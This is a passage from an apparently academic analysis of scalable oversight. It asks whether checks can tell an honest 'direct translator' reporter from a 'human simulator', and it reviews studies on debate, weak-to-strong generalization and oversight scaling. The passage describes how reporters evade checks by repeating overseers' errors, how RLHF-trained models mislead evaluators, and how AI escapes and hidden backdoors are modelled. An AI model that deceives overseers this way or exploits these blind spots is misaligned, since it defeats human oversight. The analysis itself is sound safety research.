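If one plan in 100 is good, the share of selected plans that are bad is 0.001 / 0.011, or about 9%. If one in 10,000 is good, the share is 0.001 / 0.0011, or about 91%. In both cases, the overseers judge bad plans equally accurately and the reporters disagree equally rarely over all plans. But the reporters would disagree on every bad plan in the selected group, because a human simulator would approve it and a direct translator would reject it.

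The calculation also treats all plans rated good as equal. If the bad plans among them look better than the good ones, perhaps because they exploit something the overseers find especially convincing, choosing the top-rated plan will yield a bad plan more often than calculated.

Training against an imperfect judge can produce this effect. Lang and Forré (2025) collect several examples in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In one, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a more recent experiment, people had too little time or expertise to evaluate language models' answers and computer programs, and the models misled them into overrating the work.

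Goel and colleagues tested AI judges that had to decide without an answer key whether other models' answers were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Anyone who chose between them by the judge's score would have picked the less accurate model. If the 41% also held for the written answers, at least 30 of every 71 answers that the judge accepted from the smaller model were wrong. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a problem for overseers who let an AI assistant rate plans from a similar model, though the experiment measured only correlation.

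Automated tests can have the same weakness. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering. An automated filter that examined models' attempts flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 34.1% of the full set broken. For 9.4% of the full set, their most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to passing 80.3% over eight months. The audit doesn't report how many of those passes came from incomplete fixes, but a developer who selected models by this score would have rewarded such fixes along with sound ones.

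A defender can reply that these risks depend on how much selection takes place. Suppose that overseers look at n randomly generated plans, carry out one that they rate as good, and do nothing if none qualifies. The chance that they carry out a bad plan is

[1 − (1 − b − t)ⁿ] × b / (b + t)

| Plans considered | If one plan in 100 is good | If one plan in 10,000 is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
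| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 61% |
| As many as it takes to find one rated good | 9.1% | 91% |

With ten plans the risk is only about 1% in either case, so light selection keeps the effect small. But ten plans will usually include none that the overseers rate as good. This happens about 90% of the time if one plan in 100 is good, and about 99% of the time if one in 10,000 is. If the overseers keep generating plans until one passes, they face the risk in the last row, however few plans they consider at a time. Reinforcement learning on human approval is closer to the last row because it keeps adjusting the model towards whatever people rate highly.

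The defender has a better reply when good plans are common. If half of all plans are good, bad plans make up only 0.2% of those rated good, and even heavy selection by the same standard cannot raise that share. Good plans may well be this common when a competent model does routine work. They are probably rarer in alignment research, since few ideas for solving a hard problem turn out to be right. Leike's proposal to generate up to a million such ideas and keep the best would select heavily from a pool with a low share of good candidates.

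## Whether checking the disagreements exposes a human simulator

The small-gap argument's third premise is that a check can settle the questions on which a direct translator and a human simulator disagree. Overseers have to find these questions before they can check them, but they have only one reporter and do not know which kind it is, so they have no second set of answers to compare with its answers.

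### Finding questions to check

The simplest method is a random audit. The overseers draw questions at random from those the reporter has answered and examine each one far more thoroughly than usual. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often a check overturns the reporter's answers. But when divergent cases are rare, the overseers spend nearly all their effort on questions that both kinds of reporter would have answered correctly.

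An audit would include more of the bad plans that look good if it drew only from plans the overseers had rated as good. In the earlier example, one plan in 100 is good and one in 1,000 looks good but is bad. An audit of all plans would draw one of these bad plans about once in 1,000 draws, while an audit of the plans rated as good would draw one about once in 11. These bad plans may be hard to check because they have already fooled the overseers once, but an audit of all plans would eventually turn up the same ones.

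Overseers can also train several reporters, as Christiano and colleagues advised, and check the questions on which their answers differ. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement means that at least one reporter is wrong. Suppose each training run independently produces a direct translator with probability q and a human simulator otherwise. The chance that m runs produce at least one of each is

1 − qᵐ − (1 − q)ᵐ

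With five independent runs, the chance that some but not all produce human simulators is 94% if q is 0.5 and 41% if q is 0.1. Real training runs share data and overseers, so they will probably all produce human simulators more often than this assumes. If they do, the reporters will agree on all the overseers' mistakes. Training each reporter on labels from a different group of people partly guards against this. The simulators would then disagree wherever the groups did, but a mistake that every group makes would still go unnoticed.

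Some questions that nobody could answer at first can be answered later. The vault's owner can take the diamond to a jeweller in December and compare the verdict with the reporter's answer from January. Delayed outcomes are especially useful when a check at the time would have failed. However, they come too late to prevent the harm, and they do not help with tampering that never has a visible consequence.

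The last method is to plant cases with known answers. The overseers can hold back some of the trusted operator's tricks from training and use them as a test. This avoids spending effort on unremarkable questions, but a simulator of a careful human would still pass. The overseers can also use planted cases to measure what share of known errors their own checks catch.

Overseers might also predict where they are likely to go wrong. Lang and Forré propose modelling what an evaluator believes an AI system has done, so that trainers can treat the evaluator's feedback as a judgement of that believed behaviour. They distinguish evaluators who see only part of what happened from those who see everything but cannot judge it, such as someone who reads a whole proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. With such a model, overseers could rank questions by how likely they are to misjudge them, and work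 out whether they need another camera or another expert. The work is theoretical, and they accept that nobody can model human beliefs exactly.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose a share d of questions is divergent, and a check settles a share c of those. A check on a randomly chosen question then finds a divergent case with probability dc. The chance that n independent checks all miss is (1 − dc)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of checks needed to find at least one divergent case with 95% probability:

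n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − dc)

When dc is small, n is roughly 3 divided by dc. d should include only divergent cases in which the human simulator is wrong, because a check would confirm its answer in the others.

| The model's position | d | c | dc | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely ahead of its overseers | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.0019 | 1,576 |
| Moderately ahead | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 186 |
| Far ahead | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1,497 |

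These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured d or c for a real reporter. They are based on the assumption that checks become less reliable as the model's knowledge advantage grows, because the checkers can verify a smaller share of what it knows. On that assumption, detection is hardest when the model knows only slightly more than the checkers, because there is little to find, and when it knows far more, because they fail to recognise most of what they find.

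The first and last rows need different remedies. In the first row, even a perfect check would reduce the number only from 1,576 to 1,497, but a selection method that made divergent cases ten times as common would reduce it to 157. In the last row, one question in five is already divergent, so better selection could reduce the number at most fivefold. Raising c from 1% to 10% would reduce it to 149, but that would require knowledge the overseers lack.

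The 1,576 checks in the first row are feasible. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 525 hours, or roughly 13 weeks of one person's work, which a company that trains advanced models can easily afford. Checking becomes impractical when errors are much rarer. If one question in a million is divergent and c is still 0.95, the overseers would need about 3.2 million checks.

### What one wrong answer shows

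The formula gives the chance that a sample includes a divergent case the check can settle, but the overseers may not recognise such a case. They see only that the check overturned their first judgment and that the reporter had given the same wrong answer. A simulator of first judgments always repeats a human error, but an honest reporter also repeats it if the predictor makes the same mistake.

Let e be the probability that the predictor shares a given human error. Each repeated error then multiplies the odds that the reporter is a simulator by 1/e. If the overseers start with even odds, the number of repeated errors they need to reach odds of 100 to 1 is

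m = ln(100) / ln(1/e)

| Share of human errors that the predictor also makes (e) | Odds of a simulator after one repeated error | Repeated errors needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 to 1 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 5 to 1 | 3 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 to 1 | 2 |

A small gap therefore makes imitation look like honest ignorance. The second and fourth rows correspond to the earlier example, in which the predictor is right 92% of the time and the overseers 90%. The predictor shares 80% of the overseers' errors if all of its own errors are among theirs, but only 8% if the errors are independent. The small-gap argument needs the first case, where a repeated error is also the weakest evidence of imitation. If the overseers are wrong on one question in ten and every check succeeds, finding 44 repeated errors takes about 440 checks, while finding three takes about 30.

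A correct answer to a question that people get wrong is much stronger evidence. A pure simulator of first judgments would never give one, so a single case rules it out if the check is right. A real simulator would sometimes mispredict the overseers and be right by accident. If it did so on 2% of their mistakes, one correct answer would multiply the odds of honesty by (1 − e) / 0.02, which is 5 when e is 0.9 and 40 when e is 0.2. The overseers would still have to consider a careful-human simulator, which would also get many of these questions right.

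Suppose the overseers make 186 checks and never find the reporter right where they were wrong. If the second row of the sample-size table describes the model, an honest reporter had a 5% chance of producing this record, so the evidence favours a simulator by 20 to 1. If the first row describes it, an honest reporter had a 70% chance, and the evidence favours a simulator by only 1.4 to 1. To interpret the record, the overseers therefore need an independent estimate of the gap between the model's knowledge and their own.

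The overseers can do better where the predictor's forecasts reveal what it knew, as they do in the SmartVault. Suppose the predictor forecasts in January that the jeweller will reject the diamond in December, while the reporter says that the diamond is genuine. For that question e is close to zero, and one confirmed error is nearly decisive. The overseers would have to obtain the forecast separately, because a human simulator with access to it would draw the right conclusion. They therefore have good reason to favour questions whose answers have later consequences.

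### Whether people notice the errors

All of this treats c as known. Several experiments have measured a similar quantity, how often people who examine an AI system's wrong answer realise that it is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people approve of. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

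After the models were trained, people approved of their work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | People's judgments on the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
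| Questions about a passage | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If these readers had been the overseers' check, c would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first row. If 2% of questions were divergent, the number of checks needed would have risen from 253 to 428. The trained models learned to fabricate more convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers, and write programs that passed the few tests a person was likely to try. Their programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and still made more mistakes.

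These were first judgments made under time pressure, and the correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people who had no time limit. So people could have detected all of these errors, as the third premise requires, and a longer check would presumably have caught many of them. Basing the reward on better judgments also helped. When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

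The experiment gives less reason to trust casual checks. Developers can usually tell that a model has learned to exploit a measure by looking at a few examples, but Wen and colleagues warned that developers might miss this problem because the examples would mislead them too. A probing method was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people without its developers intending it. Overseers who practise on planted errors may likewise become good at finding only those.

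### When the checker already believes the answer

A human simulator is hard to check because it gives the answer that the checker would probably have given. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on how an AI system's answer affects people who know that the system is usually, but not always, right.

In the longer one, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Afterward they were, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who were offered $15 for every correct answer. They apparently took any support for one of the model's claims as support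 for its conclusion.

Half the participants also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. Participants with the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular assistance than against assistance in general.

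Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that hiding the answer helps, but the results suggest two simple precautions. Overseers can have checkers work without seeing the reporter's answer, and they can use planted cases to find out which checkers are good at checking.

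Hiding the answer works less well against a human simulator than against other unreliable systems. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can be biased by an answer they only expect, and a checker's guess will probably match the simulator's answer. Making the checker consider the alternative may help more. In the shorter experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help on the questions the model had originally answered wrongly, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

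Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people on their own. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the original success may have come from people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only when people know things that the model does not. If the predictor knows nearly everything its overseers know, as the second premise requires, the overseers lose this way of catching its mistakes and would have to rely on what they can learn during the check.

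*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that fit the two reporters unusually well. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, the judge stated a view and then questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned answer. The last column of the table compares the adviser's position with what a reporter would have said.

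| Judge's first view | Adviser argued for | Judges who ended up right | Sessions | Comparable reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The same wrong view | 18.9% | 90 | Human simulator |
| Wrong | The truth | 74.7% | 83 | Direct translator, well-informed predictor |
| Right | The same right view | 89.6% | 135 | Either, when everyone is right |
| Right | A falsehood | 49.3% | 140 | Direct translator, mistaken predictor |

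When a judge and the adviser made the same mistake, the judge discovered it less than a fifth of the time. If overseers checked a human simulator only by questioning it, c might be about 0.19, and with 2% of questions divergent they would need almost 800 checks. When the adviser correctly told judges they were wrong, three-quarters of them accepted the correction, which suggests that an honest reporter could correct its overseers often enough to be useful. But half of the judges who had been right were persuaded when the adviser gave them false advice, so people changing their minds is poor evidence that the reporter is honest. The comparison is loose because the advisers were trying to persuade, while a reporter only has to answer.

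### Hearing both sides

In a debate, a mistaken judge hears the case for the truth whatever the reporter says. Rahman and colleagues ran another 448 sessions this way. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, but it fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong views that judges held weakly, 50.0% of those they held moderately and 33.3% of those they held strongly. The SmartVault's owner, who is sure that the memory reads don't matter, would be among the hardest to correct.

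A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger debaters and less familiar subjects. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety concerns about mirror life, before non-expert human judges. The five human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards). The debate judges started below chance, so some of their improvement may have been a return towards it.

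On a two-option question, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time changes even odds to only about 1.4 to 1, so such a check does not settle the question on its own. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Individual judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. The result on confidence needs some caution, because judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were most overconfident when they were more than 80% sure.

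A check that sometimes overturns correct judgments is a serious problem when disagreements are rare. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, 13.1% of judges' strongly held correct views became wrong. Suppose overseers use such debates on 10,000 questions and hold strong views on all of them, 20 of which are wrong. The debates would correct about 7 mistakes and create about 1,300 new ones. Even a much better check that caught 95% of mistakes and wrongly overturned only 1% of correct judgments would find 19 mistakes and raise about 100 false alarms.

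Overseers can still use debate as a screen. The 1,300 or so questions on which people changed their minds would contain mistakes at about two and a half times the rate of the original 10,000, and overseers could examine those questions with a slower, more reliable check. But about 13 of the 20 mistakes would never reach that check.

Unlike an ordinary check, debate may also provide a clue to what the predictor believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they hold. If that is generally true, overseers could have a model argue both sides and see which case it makes more convincingly. The evidence is still thin, because the judges were AI models and the researchers described their own method of measuring the debaters' beliefs as relatively weak.

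### Letting AI systems judge

Overseers who need more than 1,000 checks may want AI systems to do some of them. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges assigned a human background and set of beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues' results were much less consistent. When the AI judges received no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been chance.

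Adding more AI judges did not help by itself. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the correct answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone wrong judges switched more often than lone correct ones, and discussion among seven varied judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Overseers who use AI judges therefore have reason to mix models, as well as to avoid any that resemble the predictor.

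### Persuasive assistants

AI assistance also gives a system the chance to argue the checker out of a correct judgment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI systems with expert human persuaders. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy questions in text conversations. The debaters had helped to choose the questions, had prepared for about eight hours each and stood to win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In another experiment, an AI system raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did.

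The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI system held to roughly human length and speed made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the debaters, who had by then received coaching.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which is the more worrying finding for overseers. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up. An assistant that helps with a check could therefore mislead the overseer without arousing suspicion, perhaps only because its training rewarded convincing answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

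The study measured opinions on policy, in conversations where only one side argued, and its participants had no particular reason to verify what they read. People checking a factual answer should be harder to mislead. The effect also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

Overseers can also design their checks to remove much of the advantage. They can hold both sides of a debate to the same length, and Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words so that judges could follow. Overseers can also require a source for every claim, look up a random sample of the sources, and ask someone who has not seen the conversation to confirm any verdict that depended on that conversation. When the knowledge gap is small, they may not need AI assistance, since people can, by assumption, acquire the missing knowledge.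 As checks became harder, overseers would come to depend on that assistance, and a misleading assistant would also be harder to catch.

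## Whether small steps from model to model keep the gap small

The small-gap argument covers one model at a time, but its defenders hope that human-level models will help align stronger ones. One could extend the argument by moving up in small steps. Once a model slightly ahead of its overseers has an honest reporter, the overseers use its answers to raise their own knowledge to the model's level. The next model is then only slightly ahead of them, and they repeat the process. If this works, the gap stays small however capable the models become.

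### What each step needs

Each step depends on five conditions.

1. The current reporter tells the overseers what the predictor knows on questions they would have got wrong.
2. The overseers can use those answers when they label and check the next reporter.
3. The next model is only slightly ahead of them in every field that matters, and not just on average.
4. Training on the improved labels produces an honest reporter again.
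5. The overseers have enough time to do all this before someone builds a much stronger model.

The second condition does not require the overseers to understand everything the model knows, because they can consult the old reporter while they examine the new one. Their judgment is then only as good as that reporter. The fifth condition is outside their control. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists it among the assumptions of OpenAI's plan, which needed somewhat superhuman models to exist for long enough to finish the alignment work.

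Suppose the overseers initially answer 80% of questions correctly, each model scores two percentage points higher than the last, and each model knows everything its predecessors knew. The table compares a series of honest reporters with a series of reporters that simulate the overseers' initial judgments.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Overseers after honest reporters | Gap | Overseers after human simulators | Gap |
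|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 80% | 2 points | 80% | 2 points |
| Second | 84% | 82% | 2 points | 80% | 4 points |
| Third | 86% | 84% | 2 points | 80% | 6 points |
| Fifth | 90% | 88% | 2 points | 80% | 10 points |

The overseers learn nothing from a human simulator. If they don't realise this, they will think they have caught up and will approach the second model with more confidence than they should.

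One such failure does not necessarily ruin the whole series. If the third model's reporter were honest, the overseers could immediately catch up with that model, and the conflict between its answers and the earlier ones would give them a reason to re-examine the first two reporters. But the failure makes an honest third reporter less likely, because the overseers' labels are now wrong on more of the questions that the predictor gets right, and training on such labels favours the simulator.

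A careful-human simulator would cause trouble later. It saves the overseers the work of checking, so they do learn from it, up to the limit of what people could have found out for themselves. Beyond that limit, the gap starts to grow. The reporter would still agree with every check, so the overseers could not tell from its answers that they had reached the limit.

### How failures add up

If each step keeps the reporter honest with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps do so with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and ten steps, this is about 0.60.

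| Chance that one step keeps honesty | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

For a 95% chance of getting through ten steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. To show this by experiment with 95% confidence, developers would need almost 600 trial runs without a failure, and they would have to be able to recognise a failure.

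Making the steps smaller helps only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps rises. Suppose the overseers replace ten steps that each carry a 5% risk of failure with twenty steps half the size. If the risk per step also halves, the chance that every step succeeds stays at about 60%. If the risk per step falls by three quarters, that chance rises to 78%. But if part of the risk comes from training a new reporter, whatever the size of the step, the risk per step might fall only to 4%, and the chance of success would drop to 44%.

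Real steps would not be independent, because the same people would probably use similar methods each time. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 50%, if no two failures ever occur in the same series, to 95%, if failures always occur together. A common cause of success therefore makes it more likely that the whole series succeeds. For example, if Christiano is right that reporting the truth is simpler for a network than producing whatever answer the labels reward, this would favour honesty at every step for as long as it remained true. It might stop being true as predictors grew more complicated, even if the early steps had succeeded.

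Dependence between steps is harmful when one failure leads to others. If a simulator at step three corrupts the labels for step four, the chance that all ten steps succeed is still 60%, because that figure only covers series with no failures. But a series with one failure will tend to have several, and the final gap will be larger. Overseers can reduce this danger by finding failures and retraining before the next step. If they caught and repaired four failures in five, each step would in effect succeed 99% of the time, and all ten would succeed 90% of the time.

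### Weak models supervising stronger ones

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, measured what a model learns from a less capable supervisor. The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do. Their main measure was

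share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time supervised a newer vision model. The newer model reached 64.2%, whereas perfectly imitating its supervisor would have left it at 56.6%. The same model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so with the old classifier as supervisor it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%.

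In the main experiments, students trained on 22 language datasets recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, but students could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size.

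An extra training term that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers improved some of these results. On the language datasets, it raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. The same term made smaller students slightly worse, so it may be least useful for the small steps that the stepwise argument relies on.

Students also repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the student shared some of its errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This may count against small steps, since a student closer in size to its supervisor repeats more of its mistakes. But two similar models may also find the same questions hard,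 and the agreement rate doesn't show whether a student imitated its supervisor's errors or made them independently.

On the chatbot task, students far more capable than their supervisors improved at first, then got worse before finishing a single pass through the data, because they learned the supervisors' errors. Students closer to their supervisors typically kept improving. If the researchers had used the correct answers to choose when to stop training, students would have recovered about 5 points more on this task and about 15 points more on the language tasks, but overseers who lack those answers cannot do this.

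A further test made imitation as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question and then asking for the student's own answer. The average share recovered on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%. This is probably the paper's most important result for human simulators, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be able to predict a person's verdict without seeing it in the prompt. Ordinary students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting their supervisors.

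### Intermediate models in chess

The same paper tested the stepwise idea directly on chess puzzles, in which a model reads the moves of a game so far and must give the best next move. The researchers put two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest, instead of having the smallest label puzzles for the largest. Each model learned from the labels of the one before it and then labelled a new set of 50,000 puzzles for the next.

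In chess, when a weak model supervised much stronger ones directly, the students' accuracy levelled off as the gap widened. With intermediate models, accuracy kept rising, and the largest students benefited most. In preliminary experiments, however, the same approach brought only small improvements on the language datasets and none on the chatbot task, probably because only in chess did a wider gap reduce the share of it that students recovered. On the other tasks the share stayed about the same or increased, so shorter steps had little room to help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concluded that this kind of bootstrapping would not be enough by itself to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

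The chess models had already read many games between strong players, yet some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Poor labels had made them less able to use what they knew. In another test, the researchers trained models only on easy puzzles, with correct answers. They improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Overseers who can label only easy questions might get the same result.

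### When students inherit errors

Later theoretical research suggests that whether a student avoids its supervisor's mistakes depends partly on whether it can represent them. Li and Cai show that a student that learns in a simple linear way inherits the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. More accurate overseers may therefore be worse teachers if their remaining errors are easier to learn. A language model can presumably represent most common human misconceptions, so this filtering would probably remove few of them.

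The length of training also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image-like task in which some examples contain an easy clue to the right label, some a hard clue and some both. The weak model, which supervises the strong one, can only guess when an example has just a hard clue. With plenty of data, the strong model learns to use hard clues as well and reaches almost zero error while it still disagrees with some of the weak model's labels. If training continues until it matches all of them, its error returns to roughly the weak model's level.

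The result depends on having enough examples with both clues, so that the weak model can label them correctly and the strong model can learn which other clue goes with the label. Similarly, a reporter might learn to report an attack on the SmartVault's transistors if such attacks often occurred alongside tampering that people recognise. Searching for good-looking plans makes this overlap less common, because the search rejects plans with recognisable tampering and keeps those whose only tampering is hidden.

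*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and adds that the weak model itself must generalise well and give sensible confidence levels. Extra labels can also do harm. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) found that a student with the same capacity as its teacher can outperform it, but only within certain ranges of the number of labels, because the student learns too little from too few labels and picks up the teacher's errors from too many. When the student had more capacity than its teacher, extra labels were harmful in some conditions and helpful in others.

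Li and Cai show that overseers without true answers cannot always tell whether further training on their labels will help or hurt. They construct two situations that look identical without those answers, so no procedure can reliably distinguish them. Training on a particular supervisor's labels makes the student more accurate than that supervisor in one situation and less accurate in the other. A modest number of verified answers can show which situation applies. The stepwise argument therefore requires new verified answers for each model, covering the kinds of question on which the overseers' own labels might mislead it.

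### Oversight as a contest

Training on weak labels is one way for a weaker system to control a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied another, in which an overseer tries to catch a stronger opponent that is trying to defeat it. They measured general capability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning.

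The researchers then had models play four games against one another and gave each model two more ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They fitted lines to these ratings to estimate how skill at each role grows with general capability. The table gives their estimates for an overseer that starts 400 points below its final opponent and uses the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
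|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap, since the weakest and strongest models that Engels and colleagues tested were only 274 points apart.

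Their model of repeated oversight is close to the stepwise argument. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next if it passes, and every step has to succeed. Let D be the total gap in general capability, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's advantage over an opponent of the same general capability. If skill at both roles rises point for point with general capability, the chance that all the steps succeed is

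P = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives the following results.

| Overseer's advantage at equal capability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

More steps help only up to a point, and they never help if the overseer has no advantage. As the steps shrink, the opponent at each one becomes no stronger than the overseer, but the overseer can still lose to an equal, and every extra step adds another chance of losing. Engels and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. They find that one step is best in games that favour the opponent, while the best number increases with the gap in games that favour the overseer. In some of the cases they calculated, using the best number of steps raised the chance of success from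 about 5% to about 95%.

The best number of steps also depends on whether the overseers or their opponents gain more from extra capability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseers gained more, so more steps were better for larger gaps. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more. Two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best beyond it. The stronger models in that game wrote working faults more often, but they did not hide them any better.

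The researchers measured only single steps and multiplied the results, though they acknowledge that in practice a failure at one step might affect the next. They also had to instruct the models to be deceptive. A human simulator isn't trying to beat its overseer, so these percentages do not estimate how often one would escape notice. For reporters, small steps are worth taking if checking a reporter is easier than fooling the checker when both sides are equally capable. The number of steps should stay small unless that advantage is large.

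### Models in place of human overseers

These experiments use models as supervisors because this makes the experiments easier to repeat, and they use questions with known answers because researchers couldn't score the results otherwise. Both choices affect what researchers can learn about reporters from the experiments.

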